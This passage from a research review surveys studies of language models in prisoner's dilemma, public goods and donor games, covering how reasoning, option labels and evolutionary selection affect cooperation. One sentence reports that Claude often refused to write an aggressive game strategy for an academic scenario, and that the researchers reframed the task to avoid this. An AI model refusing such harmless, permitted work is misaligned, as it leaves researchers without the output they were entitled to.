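| Lorè and Heydari | gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, gpt-4 (no snapshot given), Llama 2 | Changes with the story | 1, known | No | No | 300 per combination |
| Kundu and colleagues | Nine models, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | Maximize own points | 1, known | No | Yes | 10 per decision |
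| Yadav and colleagues | Eight models, mostly from 2025 | Maximize total revenue and cooperate | 20, known | Yes | A private note each round | About 5 per condition |

When two prompts differ in only one sentence, the difference in cooperation rates shows how sensitive the model is to that sentence. It does not show how much of the remaining cooperation comes from the model itself and how much comes from the rest of the prompt.

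Phelps and Russell's control group cooperated 56% of the time, which is the natural baseline for judging the other characters. But one of the group's three descriptions was "You are a helpful assistant", which is hardly neutral in a game about helping. Even without a description, the rules, the payoffs and the names of the options would still influence the model. Phelps and Russell argue that GPT has no "intrinsic" character beneath the ones that prompts produce.

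The names of the options can strongly affect whether models cooperate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 to 72 billion parameters played the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves while researchers changed the prompt one step at a time. The larger models cooperated close to 100% of the time even after the researchers removed a hint about the equilibrium, then removed the game's familiar framing, and then rescaled the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two.

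*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares a standard prompt, which labels the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", with a moralized one, in which the options are to "cooperate fairly" or to "exploit" the other person for personal gain. The payoffs and the goal of maximizing points are the same in both. Both prompts also use "cooperate", a word of praise, though many researchers would call the standard one neutral. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the added moral language but not the effect of the word "cooperate" itself.

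Labels cannot explain all of the disagreement between studies. *CoopEval*'s models defected when their options were called A0 and A1, which fits the result with circles and squares. But Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated in Gao and Raffo's games, where the options were colors, and GPT-4 cooperated with its copy when Akata and colleagues called the options Option J and Option F.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares plain, moralized and risk-based wordings of one prisoner's dilemma. Also varying the supposedly neutral prompt, with random labels, different orders and no mention of helpfulness, would show how far a baseline depends on its wording. If a model cooperated under all of those versions, no single phrase could explain the cooperation, but the rules they share still could.

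## What happens when models reason before choosing

The idea that cooperation might be a first impulse comes from research on people. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. People forced to decide quickly also cooperated more than people who had time to reflect. The researchers concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they think.

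Later experiments gave conflicting results. Tinghög and colleagues (2013) and Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) failed to reproduce the effect, and Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. Rand defended the original claim in 2016 with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. Speed is also an ambiguous measure, since a person who answers quickly may be acting on impulse, may have misread the rules, or may find the choice easy.

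Researchers can ask a language model to answer with or without written reasoning and repeat the question hundreds of times. Li and Shirado (2025) used this approach to look for the same pattern in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*.

### Asking GPT-4o to think first

Li and Shirado began with a public goods game for four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. A contributor gives up 100 points and gets 50 back, while each of the other three players gains 50. Everyone ends with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does.

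The prompt gave the rules but no goal, with a note that everything else, "such as preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction, is uncertain". GPT-4o made only one choice, but the prompt did not specify that the game would end there.

When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then had it write a fixed number of reasoning steps before its conclusion (chain of thought). With five or six steps, the cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In another condition, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to "Consider the outcomes and respond again". This reduced cooperation by 57.7%, which would leave a rate of about 41%.

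Neither method involves telling the model to defect, but both change more than how much it reasons. The chain-of-thought answers had to follow a fixed data format, while the ordinary answers were plain text. The reflection prompt draws the model's attention to the outcomes, and asking for a second answer can suggest that the first was wrong. Since nearly all of GPT-4o's first answers were cooperative, any tendency to change its answer would have lowered the cooperation rate. Giving the same reflection prompt to a model that starts by defecting would show whether reflection makes models more selfish or just more likely to switch answers.

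The reasoning steps may also introduce a goal that the prompt left out. In a five-step example from Li and Shirado's preprint, GPT-4o clarified the objective, considered the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, and compared them. The preprint gives the last step as "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The prompt had not told GPT-4o to pursue its own interest, but once it had written that step, defecting followed almost automatically.

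Thinking may have revealed what GPT-4o would choose once it understood the game. GPT-4o may also have been imitating textbook analyses of such games, which assume that each player is self-interested. A single example cannot show how often this happened. A useful next step would be to compare cooperation in the trials where the model added a selfish goal with cooperation in the trials where it did not.

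### Models with and without reasoning training

Li and Shirado next compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, again with 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives double. The table also includes the dictator game, played with 100 points.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed | Dictator game: points given |
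|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 49.6 |
| o1 | 16 | 20 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 | 2 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 64 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |

The reasoning version cooperated less or gave less in all 15 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated almost every time when it reasoned. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without writing out any reasoning. General stinginess does not explain this, because it gave away nearly half of its points in the dictator game.

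Some of the high cooperation rates could reflect a preference for whichever option came first. Cooperating was always Option A, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that they did not randomize the order. In two other games, Option A was to punish someone and the alternative was to do nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96 times out of 100 in all four of these games, which is consistent with a preference for the first option. Such a preference cannot explain GPT-4o's behavior, because GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 times in one of the punishment games. It also can't explain the near-equal splits in the dictator game, which had no lettered options.

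The punishment games provide evidence against the idea that reasoning makes models purely self-interested. In one of them, the model learns that a player has taken points from someone else, and it can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. A purely self-interested player would not do this. The reasoning model o1 punished the offender in 59 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o, which partly fits the idea. But DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in either dilemma, punished the offender in all 100 trials. It may have recognized the two dilemmas as standard problems whose textbook answer is to defect, and judged the less familiar case by what seemed fair.

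### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

Defecting might still be the better strategy if it earned more over time. To test this, Li and Shirado had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. They ran every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 agents 100 times. They did not tell the agents in advance that there would be more rounds. After each round, the agents learned what the group had done and received another 100 points.

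Li and Shirado report average total payoffs of 3,932 points for groups of four GPT-4o agents and 740 for groups of four o1 agents. These figures only make sense as gains above the 4,000 points that four players would take home over ten rounds if none of them ever contributed. The most a group could gain is also 4,000, so the GPT-4o groups achieved about 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups about 19%. In points taken home, the GPT-4o groups earned roughly 7,900 and the o1 groups 4,700, which is a large difference but much smaller than the fivefold difference in gains.

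In a mixed group, o1 did better than its partners at first. If three GPT-4o agents contribute 100 points each and one o1 agent contributes nothing, the pot doubles from 300 to 600 and each player receives 150. The GPT-4o agents end the round with 150 points, and o1 ends with 250 because it kept its own 100. That advantage shrank because GPT-4o contributed less after playing with o1, especially when the group had several o1 agents.

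GPT-4o also influenced o1, which cooperated somewhat more when the two played together. But in groups with two of each, overall cooperation still dropped from 57.5% to below 50%. Since o1 responded to its partners, it was not just applying the textbook answer every round. It did not learn that a group of four could double its points by contributing, even after up to nine rounds of results.

### A longer game with rewards and punishments

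People often sustain contributions in public goods games by punishing players who give nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models the same opportunity. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds without talking to one another. In each round, each agent first chose one of two groups, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. Members could reward and punish each other in only one of the groups. The prompt included the round number but not the total number of rounds or a goal.

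The multiplier is 1.6. Each agent also gets 20 tokens for the second stage of the round, and members of the sanctioning group can spend theirs to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gives the recipient one token as a reward or takes away three as a punishment.

Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group and contribute everything. The pot of 140 grows to 224, which pays 32 to each agent, and with the 20 unspent tokens each has 52. If one agent contributes nothing, the pot of 120 grows to 192 and pays about 27.4 to each. The six contributors have 47.4 each, while the free-rider has 67.4, which is 15.4 more than if it had contributed. But if each contributor spends one token on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 49.4, less than the 52 it would have had by contributing. The punishers are left with 46.4 each, so each would be better off leaving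 the punishing to the others.

| Model | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
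| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B contributed close to the 18.3 tokens that people gave in the experiment the researchers based their game on. The o1-mini agents moved away from the sanctioning group, and their contributions eventually fell to zero.

The researchers also tried other settings with o1-mini, using one run each. When they raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, the giver lost less by contributing and the group gained more, but o1-mini gave only 1.4 tokens, so it did not seem to respond much to how valuable its contribution would be. It gave 5 tokens when its endowment was 10 and 6 when its endowment was 40.

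### More reasoning and more contributions in o3-mini

The three o3-mini rows show a single model (o3-mini-2025-01-31) at different levels of reasoning effort. Its contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as effort increased, the opposite of what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude about reasoning in general. The high-effort result comes from one run, so the final increase may be due to chance.

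Average earnings did not follow contributions. Each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, and rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. Each token spent on punishment takes three more from the punished agent, so the group loses four. The average payoff should therefore be 40, plus 0.6 for each token contributed, minus 4 for each token spent on punishment. This formula gives 48.2 for GPT-4o, which contributed 13.7 tokens on average and hardly punished anyone, and its actual payoff was 48.1.

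High-effort o3-mini should have earned about 47.5 on this basis but earned 37.0. The gap implies around 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round. Its groups contributed more than those of any other reasoning model, yet earned less than groups that neither contributed nor punished. GPT-4o-mini lost tokens in the same way and earned less than o1-preview. The ordinary models therefore consistently contributed more than the reasoning models but didn't always earn more.

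A larger problem with treating this experiment as a test of reasoning is that all the models, including Llama-3.3-70B, had to write out their reasons. The prompt for choosing a group also included the instruction "Reason deeply about the best strategy". The experiment therefore compares models trained to reason at length with models prompted to reason. Llama wrote reasons for every decision and still gave almost everything. It gave about the same amount in the "community project" version of the game, where the answer format put the contribution before the reasons.

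### What the written reasons show

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the agents' explanations into categories. In the models whose cooperation grew, 91.5% of the explanations for contributions included an argument about cooperation, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. Free-riding came up in 28.3% of o1-mini's explanations and almost never in those of the cooperative models.

However, 84.5% of the cooperative models' explanations also mentioned maximizing payoffs. One of Llama's explanations included the aim to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a giver gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed, so a full contribution loses 15.4 tokens. The explanation also mentioned possible rewards, but Llama would have needed 16 reward tokens in a round to cover that loss. Llama might have recovered the loss by influencing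 the others' later contributions, but it did not calculate whether it would.

By contrast, o1-mini correctly wrote that contributing nothing maximized its payoff if the others' contributions stayed the same. If these explanations reflect how the models chose, Llama was more generous than o1-mini partly because its arithmetic was worse. The calculations don't show how much weight either model gave the group's welfare.

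But the explanations may not reflect how the models chose. Yadav and colleagues found talk of leverage and bargaining in o3's private notes, but they caution that a model may write such reasons to justify a choice rather than to reach it. To tell which, researchers would need to change the reasoning and check whether the choice changes too.

### Turning reasoning on and off in one model

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than whether they reason. OpenAI released them about seven months apart, and Li and Shirado had to assume that they were trained on similar data. The same problem affects *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which compares older models such as GPT-4o with newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and acknowledges that the two groups also differ in scale, training data and safety tuning.

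Two of Li and Shirado's pairs come closer to a fair test because each compares the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen3-30B, with extended thinking on and off. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen made 100 cooperative choices without thinking and none with it, while Claude made 100 without and 96 with. Reasoning clearly caused Qwen's change but had very little effect on Claude. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not it reasoned.

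Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, ran the largest test of this kind, with seven open models in four games. Copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted the agents to aim for long-term rewards and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times. They also compared agents that reasoned step by step with agents that gave only their decision.

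| Model and game | Past rounds shown | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 100% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-12B, prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 99.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, prisoner's dilemma | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 80 | 100% | 6.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, traveler's dilemma | 80 | 100% | 35.3% |
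| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | 80 | About 0% | 53% |

Reasoning led most of the seven models to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when a partner could return the cooperation, and to defect otherwise. When the agents could see no past rounds, all seven models earned more without reasoning, but defecting makes sense there because a partner who cannot see the past cannot reward or punish it. When the agents could see one previous round, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time while reasoning, and five kept cooperating nearly always with longer histories.

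Reasoning did more harm in the trust game. Llama cooperated about half the time with two past rounds in its prompt and only 6.9% of the time with 80. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning lists old defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. To check whether the content of the history mattered, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

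They highlight falls in cooperation of 93 percentage points for Llama, 77 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 65 for Gemma. Each figure comes from the game in which reasoning reduced that model's cooperation most. Gemma's fall was in the traveler's dilemma, but reasoning raised its cooperation by 53 points in the public goods game.

Without reasoning, Gemma may have picked the last option regardless of the game. This would explain why it never contributed in the public goods game, where the cooperative option was A0, and always cooperated in the traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative option was A3, the highest claim. Shuffling the options would test this explanation. If it is correct, Gemma responded to the game itself only when it reasoned first.

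The content of the reasoning can also change how much a model cooperates. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on explanations from the public goods game that focused on long-term consequences. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to 99.9% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. They selected the explanations by style, not by the choice that followed, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model could have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

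Some other comparisons found little effect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, tests two models with and without extended thinking. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. A model's developer was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than whether it used reasoning.

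These games mostly lasted ten rounds, and the standard models could also write out their reasons before choosing, so the thinking versions mainly added a longer chain of thought. That might explain why the differences were small, since most of GPT-4o's decline in cooperation in Li and Shirado's experiment had appeared after five or six reasoning steps.

Kundu and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash how similar its partner was and varied the model's reasoning effort. At high effort, it switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating at about 50% similarity, the threshold given by the payoff calculation. At low effort, the change was much more gradual. In this case, more reasoning mainly made the model follow the calculation more exactly, and it did not make the model more selfish overall.

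| | Models | Stated goal | Rounds | Talk | Written reasoning | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | GPT-4o, o1 and eight others, no snapshots given | None | 1, or 10 without notice | No | Varied | 100 per setting |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | gpt-4o-2024-08-06, o1-mini-2024-09-12 and others | None | 15, total not given | No | Yes, for all models | 5, or 1 for the two costliest |
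| Liu and colleagues | Seven open models | Long-term total reward | Up to 500, with a 99% chance of another | No | On or off | 3 per setting |
| Affonso | 25 models | None in the sample prompt | Mostly 10, known | No | Yes, with extra thinking in three models | 5 per pairing, or 1 for the largest models |

### Is the first answer the spontaneous one?

GPT-4o's immediate cooperation is spontaneous in the broad sense, because nobody asked for it, and in Rand's sense, because it came before reflection. Wu and colleagues would probably not count it as spontaneous, because a model that answers once without reasoning has little chance to discover the benefits of cooperating. In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o defected more often when it had a chance to think about the benefits.

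Li and Shirado suggest that giving comes easily to models because developers train them with human feedback to behave in ways that people approve of. They trace the greed to reasoning techniques that researchers first developed to beat experts at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The first explanation is plausible, though they did not test a model without that training. The second is more doubtful, because developers also train reasoning models on mathematics and exam questions, which have right answers but no opponent. That training could be enough to make a model look for the "correct" move in a prisoner's dilemma.

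A model's answer after reflection depends on what it reflects on, so it is not necessarily closer to the model's real preference than its quick answer. At the lake, telling agents to consider what would happen if everyone took the same amount helped them preserve the fish. In GPT-4o's five-step example, the reasoning ended with self-interest. Researchers partly elicit both results by asking for the reasoning, even if they do not say where it should lead.

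Cooperation that persists after reasoning is better evidence of a cooperative disposition, since it doesn't depend on overlooking the selfish option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest example, cooperating 96 times out of 100 after extended thinking. But the prompt left future interaction uncertain, so Claude may have cooperated because its partner might return the favor. A prompt stating that the game would be played only once, by strangers who would never meet again, would remove that reason to cooperate.

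For deployed agents, results from tests that let the model reason first usually matter more. A purchasing or negotiating agent is likely to plan before it acts, so a high cooperation rate in one-word answers may not predict how it behaves in use.

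## Strategies that spread or die out over generations

People who use AI agents can keep or copy the setups that earn the most and drop the rest, so the strategies in use can change even when the models stay the same. Several studies simulate this process by having models play a social dilemma or write strategies for one, then giving the highest scorers a larger share of the next generation. Cooperation can then spread or disappear without anyone asking for it to.

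### Giving to strangers

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 copies of a model play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how many units to give up. The other receives twice that amount. The roles alternate, and no two agents meet twice.

A recipient therefore cannot give anything back to the donor. A selfish agent has a reason to give only if its later partners treat generous agents better, which is called indirect reciprocity. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a similar game in which agents can gossip about one another. Vallinder and Hughes instead showed each donor what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

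In one example from the prompts, the donor holds 74 units and the recipient 56, and the record shows that the recipient has just given away 60% of its units. If the donor gives half, or 37 units, it keeps 37, the recipient goes from 56 to 130, and the pair's total rises from 130 to 167. The donor can recover its loss only from other agents.

Gifts also compound. If nobody gives, everyone ends with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, the recipients hold 30 units after the first round and pass them on in the second, leaving their partners with 60. The amount doubles each round, so after 12 rounds half the agents hold 61,440 units and the others hold none, for an average of 30,720.

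Before playing, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. The six agents with the most units at the end survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model. The researchers told the agents to maximize their own units and that the best-performing half would survive, but didn't tell them how many rounds there would be. The survival rule gave agents an extra reason to keep everything, because each gift gave a rival twice as many units as the donor gave up.

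Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies grew richer on average from one generation to the next, while GPT-4o's grew poorer and Gemini 1.5 Flash's barely changed. In the best run for each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. One first-generation Claude strategy opened by giving 40%, while one from the tenth generation opened with 62% and gave less to partners who had been stingy. In the GPT-4o examples, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

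The pattern was the same when the researchers multiplied gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. Shortening the record to one round weakened the growth in Claude's societies and ended Gemini's small gains. Knowing how a partner's earlier partners behaved apparently helped, perhaps because agents could judge whether a small gift had been deserved, or because they had a better idea of what was normal.

### Why two of the five Claude societies failed

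Claude's average combines runs with different outcomes. Giving rose sharply in three runs but not in the other two, although the model and the prompts were the same. In the first generation, agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some level of generosity is bound to end in mutual defection. This is plausible because many of the strategies tie each gift to what the partner gave last time, so small gifts lead to more small gifts, and the next generation then learns from agents that did well in a stingy society. But there were only five runs, and even if first-generation generosity made no difference, the two that ended in defection would be the two least generous at the start one time in ten. Starting some societies with fixed opening gifts of 40% and others with 60%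 would test the idea directly.

In a second version of the game, a donor could also punish a recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Claude's societies were even richer than in the first version, GPT-4o's changed little, and Gemini's were much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65%, and Claude agents in 0.06%.

Claude punished only a handful of times in several thousand encounters, too few to have removed many free-riders. The threat of punishment might have been enough to produce the improvement, since the prompt included a warning that other agents could punish too. The improvement could also be due to chance, because results again varied widely between Claude's runs.

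### Selection or rewriting?

Giving could rise over generations because generous agents survive more often, or because new agents make the strategies they read more generous. Vallinder and Hughes cannot rule out the second explanation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. The researchers call this effect quite weak.

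*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used a control that separates the two explanations, although its experiment involved arithmetic, not cooperation. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts answered questions for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. The agents knew nothing about how the market paid them.

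When the market fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it charged them for the length of their answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the surviving prompts included instructions not to write out the working. In the control, the researchers removed and copied agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough that an evolutionary study without such a control could mistake random change for an effect of selection.

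The same check would work for the donor game. If Claude's giving still rose when survivors were chosen at random, the cause would be how Claude revises advice, not the success of generous agents.

### Writing a whole strategy in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then turned these strategies into computer programs. With each of three prompting styles, each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The default style described the game in the language of game theory. In the "refine" style, the model also criticized and rewrote its strategy. In the "prose" style, it first planned for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted the plan to the game.

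Neutral strategies are the most relevant to spontaneous cooperation because the prompt asked for neither kindness nor aggression. With the default prompt, they cooperated with one another in almost every round. Most cooperated first and then played something close to tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that training may have given the models a cooperative bias, or that the models cannot distinguish "neutral" from "cooperative" in this game.

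Self-interest would also explain the cooperation. A purely selfish player who knew the literature might well have written the same programs, because the matches lasted 1,000 rounds and tit-for-tat is famously successful in long matches. The models may have drawn on that literature, since they seemed to recognize the game even in the prose version.

Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics sharing their findings, which is one sign of a disposition to cooperate. This sign is absent from the final design because the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering, where refusals were no longer a problem.

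To add selection, Willis and colleagues simulated groups of 12 players. Each player has one attitude and uses a randomly chosen strategy with that attitude in each match. After everyone has played everyone else, the simulation copies one player, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all 12 share an attitude. If attitudes didn't affect scores, an attitude that started with a third of the players would take over in a third of the runs.

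The average points per round for GPT-4o's default strategies show why the starting mix matters.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

In a group of four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral players, an aggressive player averages about 2.08 points against the other eleven, and a cooperative player averages 2.47. Aggressive players took over in only 14% of these runs. With eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, aggressive and cooperative players both average 1.94, so neither has an advantage. Aggressive players then took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly their starting share of 67%.

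### The same test on newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied this protocol to four newer models, with 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggression took over, first from an equal start and then from an aggressive majority.

| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
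| GPT-4o | 14 / 66 | 13 / 35 | 19 / 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 36 | 14 / 41 | 16 / 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 12 | 5 / 32 | 23 / 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 | 24 / 65 | 21 / 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 36 | 19 / 60 | 27 / 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 22 | 12 / 46 | 4 / 28 |

Aggressive strategies still took over less often than their starting share would predict in every condition, though sometimes only slightly. When all attitudes started with equal shares, the cooperative one took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of new model and style, and the neutral one narrowly led in the other two.

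Prompting style mattered about as much as the provider, which Zúñiga Bolívar calls the strongest correlate of the outcome. When the new models started from an aggressive majority, changing the prompting style shifted a model's result by 24 to 47 percentage points, while changing the model within one style shifted the result by 24 to 34. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted aggression better than any other model with the default prompt, but it was close to the worst after criticizing its own strategies.

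However, cooperation does not always collapse when "aggressive" strategies take over. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refined aggressive strategies averaged 2.43 points per round when they played each other, compared with 1.02 for GPT-5.4 Mini's default aggressive strategies. Full cooperation scores 3 points per round and full defection scores 1. Self-criticism seems to have helped Claude's aggressive strategies partly by making them less aggressive.

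When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake, aggression took over more often from an equal start with all four new models and all three styles. With the same error rate and an aggressive majority at the start, it took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make it easier to get away with occasional defection, since the other player can't be sure it was deliberate.

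The old and new results are not fully comparable because Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn every strategy into code, while Zúñiga Bolívar had each provider's own model do it. Differences in programming could therefore affect the scores. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up, removed this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to convert strategies by DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. With the default prompt and an equal start, aggressive strategies took over in only 1% to 9% of runs.

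The cooperative attitude won most often in six of the follow-up's 12 combinations. That count rose to nine when a different model converted about a tenth of the strategies again, because cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly tied. The share of aggressive takeovers is the more reliable measure, since it changed by at most four percentage points. However, the 500 runs in each condition reuse one set of 75 strategies, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the model wrote a new set.

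### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

In a two-player match, a player can retaliate against whoever defected. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups, in which players learn only how many others cooperated in the last round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for three 20-round games: a public goods game, a game in which at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that regrows.

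The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After playing four games, each user compared their payoff with another user's and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude, but not their exact strategy. Copying depended only loosely on success, as users had a 50% chance of copying an equally successful peer and only a 73% chance of copying one whose payoff was higher by the largest possible amount.

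After 2,000 generations, group size made a large difference. Welfare in this table is scaled from the group's worst possible total payoff (0%) to its best (100%).

| | Public goods | Disaster | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4, collective users | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Groups of 4, welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Groups of 64, collective users | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Groups of 64, welfare | 4% | 23% | 15% |

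The evolved groups' 23% in the disaster game is no better than the roughly 24% they would have scored if none of the 64 players had contributed. A group with no contributors scores above zero because the lowest possible total comes from missing the target by a single contributor, when many players contribute for nothing.

Part of the explanation is that a contributor in this public goods game gets back half of what they give in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Chance also helps small groups. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only collective users, while a group of 64 almost never will. The high payoffs in these all-collective groups encourage others to copy their members.

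Changing the number of games per generation hardly affected the results. Stronger selection generally left fewer collective users, and larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes.

In the public goods game with groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with a selfish GPT-5.4 Mini. Yet the same model's aggressive strategies rarely took over in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player matches. The studies also differ in attitudes and game length, so group size is not the only possible reason. Still, a model's record in two-player games is a poor guide to how it will affect a large, anonymous group.

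### Models among classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, went back to having models choose each move. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, six of which included an OpenAI model, a Gemini model, and ten hand-written programs, such as tit-for-tat and grim. They instructed the models to maximize their total score and told them how likely the match was to end after each round.

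These six tournaments began with two copies of each type and had five phases. To calculate how many copies of a type would enter the next phase, the researchers divided its score per move by the average for all types, squared the result, and multiplied that by the type's current number of copies. Squaring exaggerates small advantages, so a type that scores 20% above average grows by 44%.

The models differed most when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. Another round was then too unlikely to make cooperating worthwhile, even with a partner that would respond to a single defection by defecting forever. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7%. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting held the other eight.

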